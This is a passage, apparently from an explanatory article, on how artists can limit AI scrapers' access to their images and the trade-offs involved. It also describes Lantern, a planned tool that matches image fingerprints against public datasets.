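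Of these routes, only access limits physically prevent collection. A site can require an account, restrict how many pages each visitor may load, or show strangers only small versions of pictures. In Singapore, a registration page may also improve the owner's legal position. But an artist who hides her work from scrapers also hides it from many potential clients. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, accepts that AI scrapers can overload websites but argues that locking them all out would also hurt journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive.

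Zhang and the first Cara scraper are building a tool called Lantern to help owners find out what happened to their pictures. As 林 describes it, an artist stores a digital fingerprint of each picture, and Lantern regularly checks new public datasets for matches and sends the artist a link. It can't check private datasets, and its developers haven't yet said how often it will find a match or when it will open. A match would show that someone had collected the picture, but not whether a model had learned anything from it, with or without the noise.
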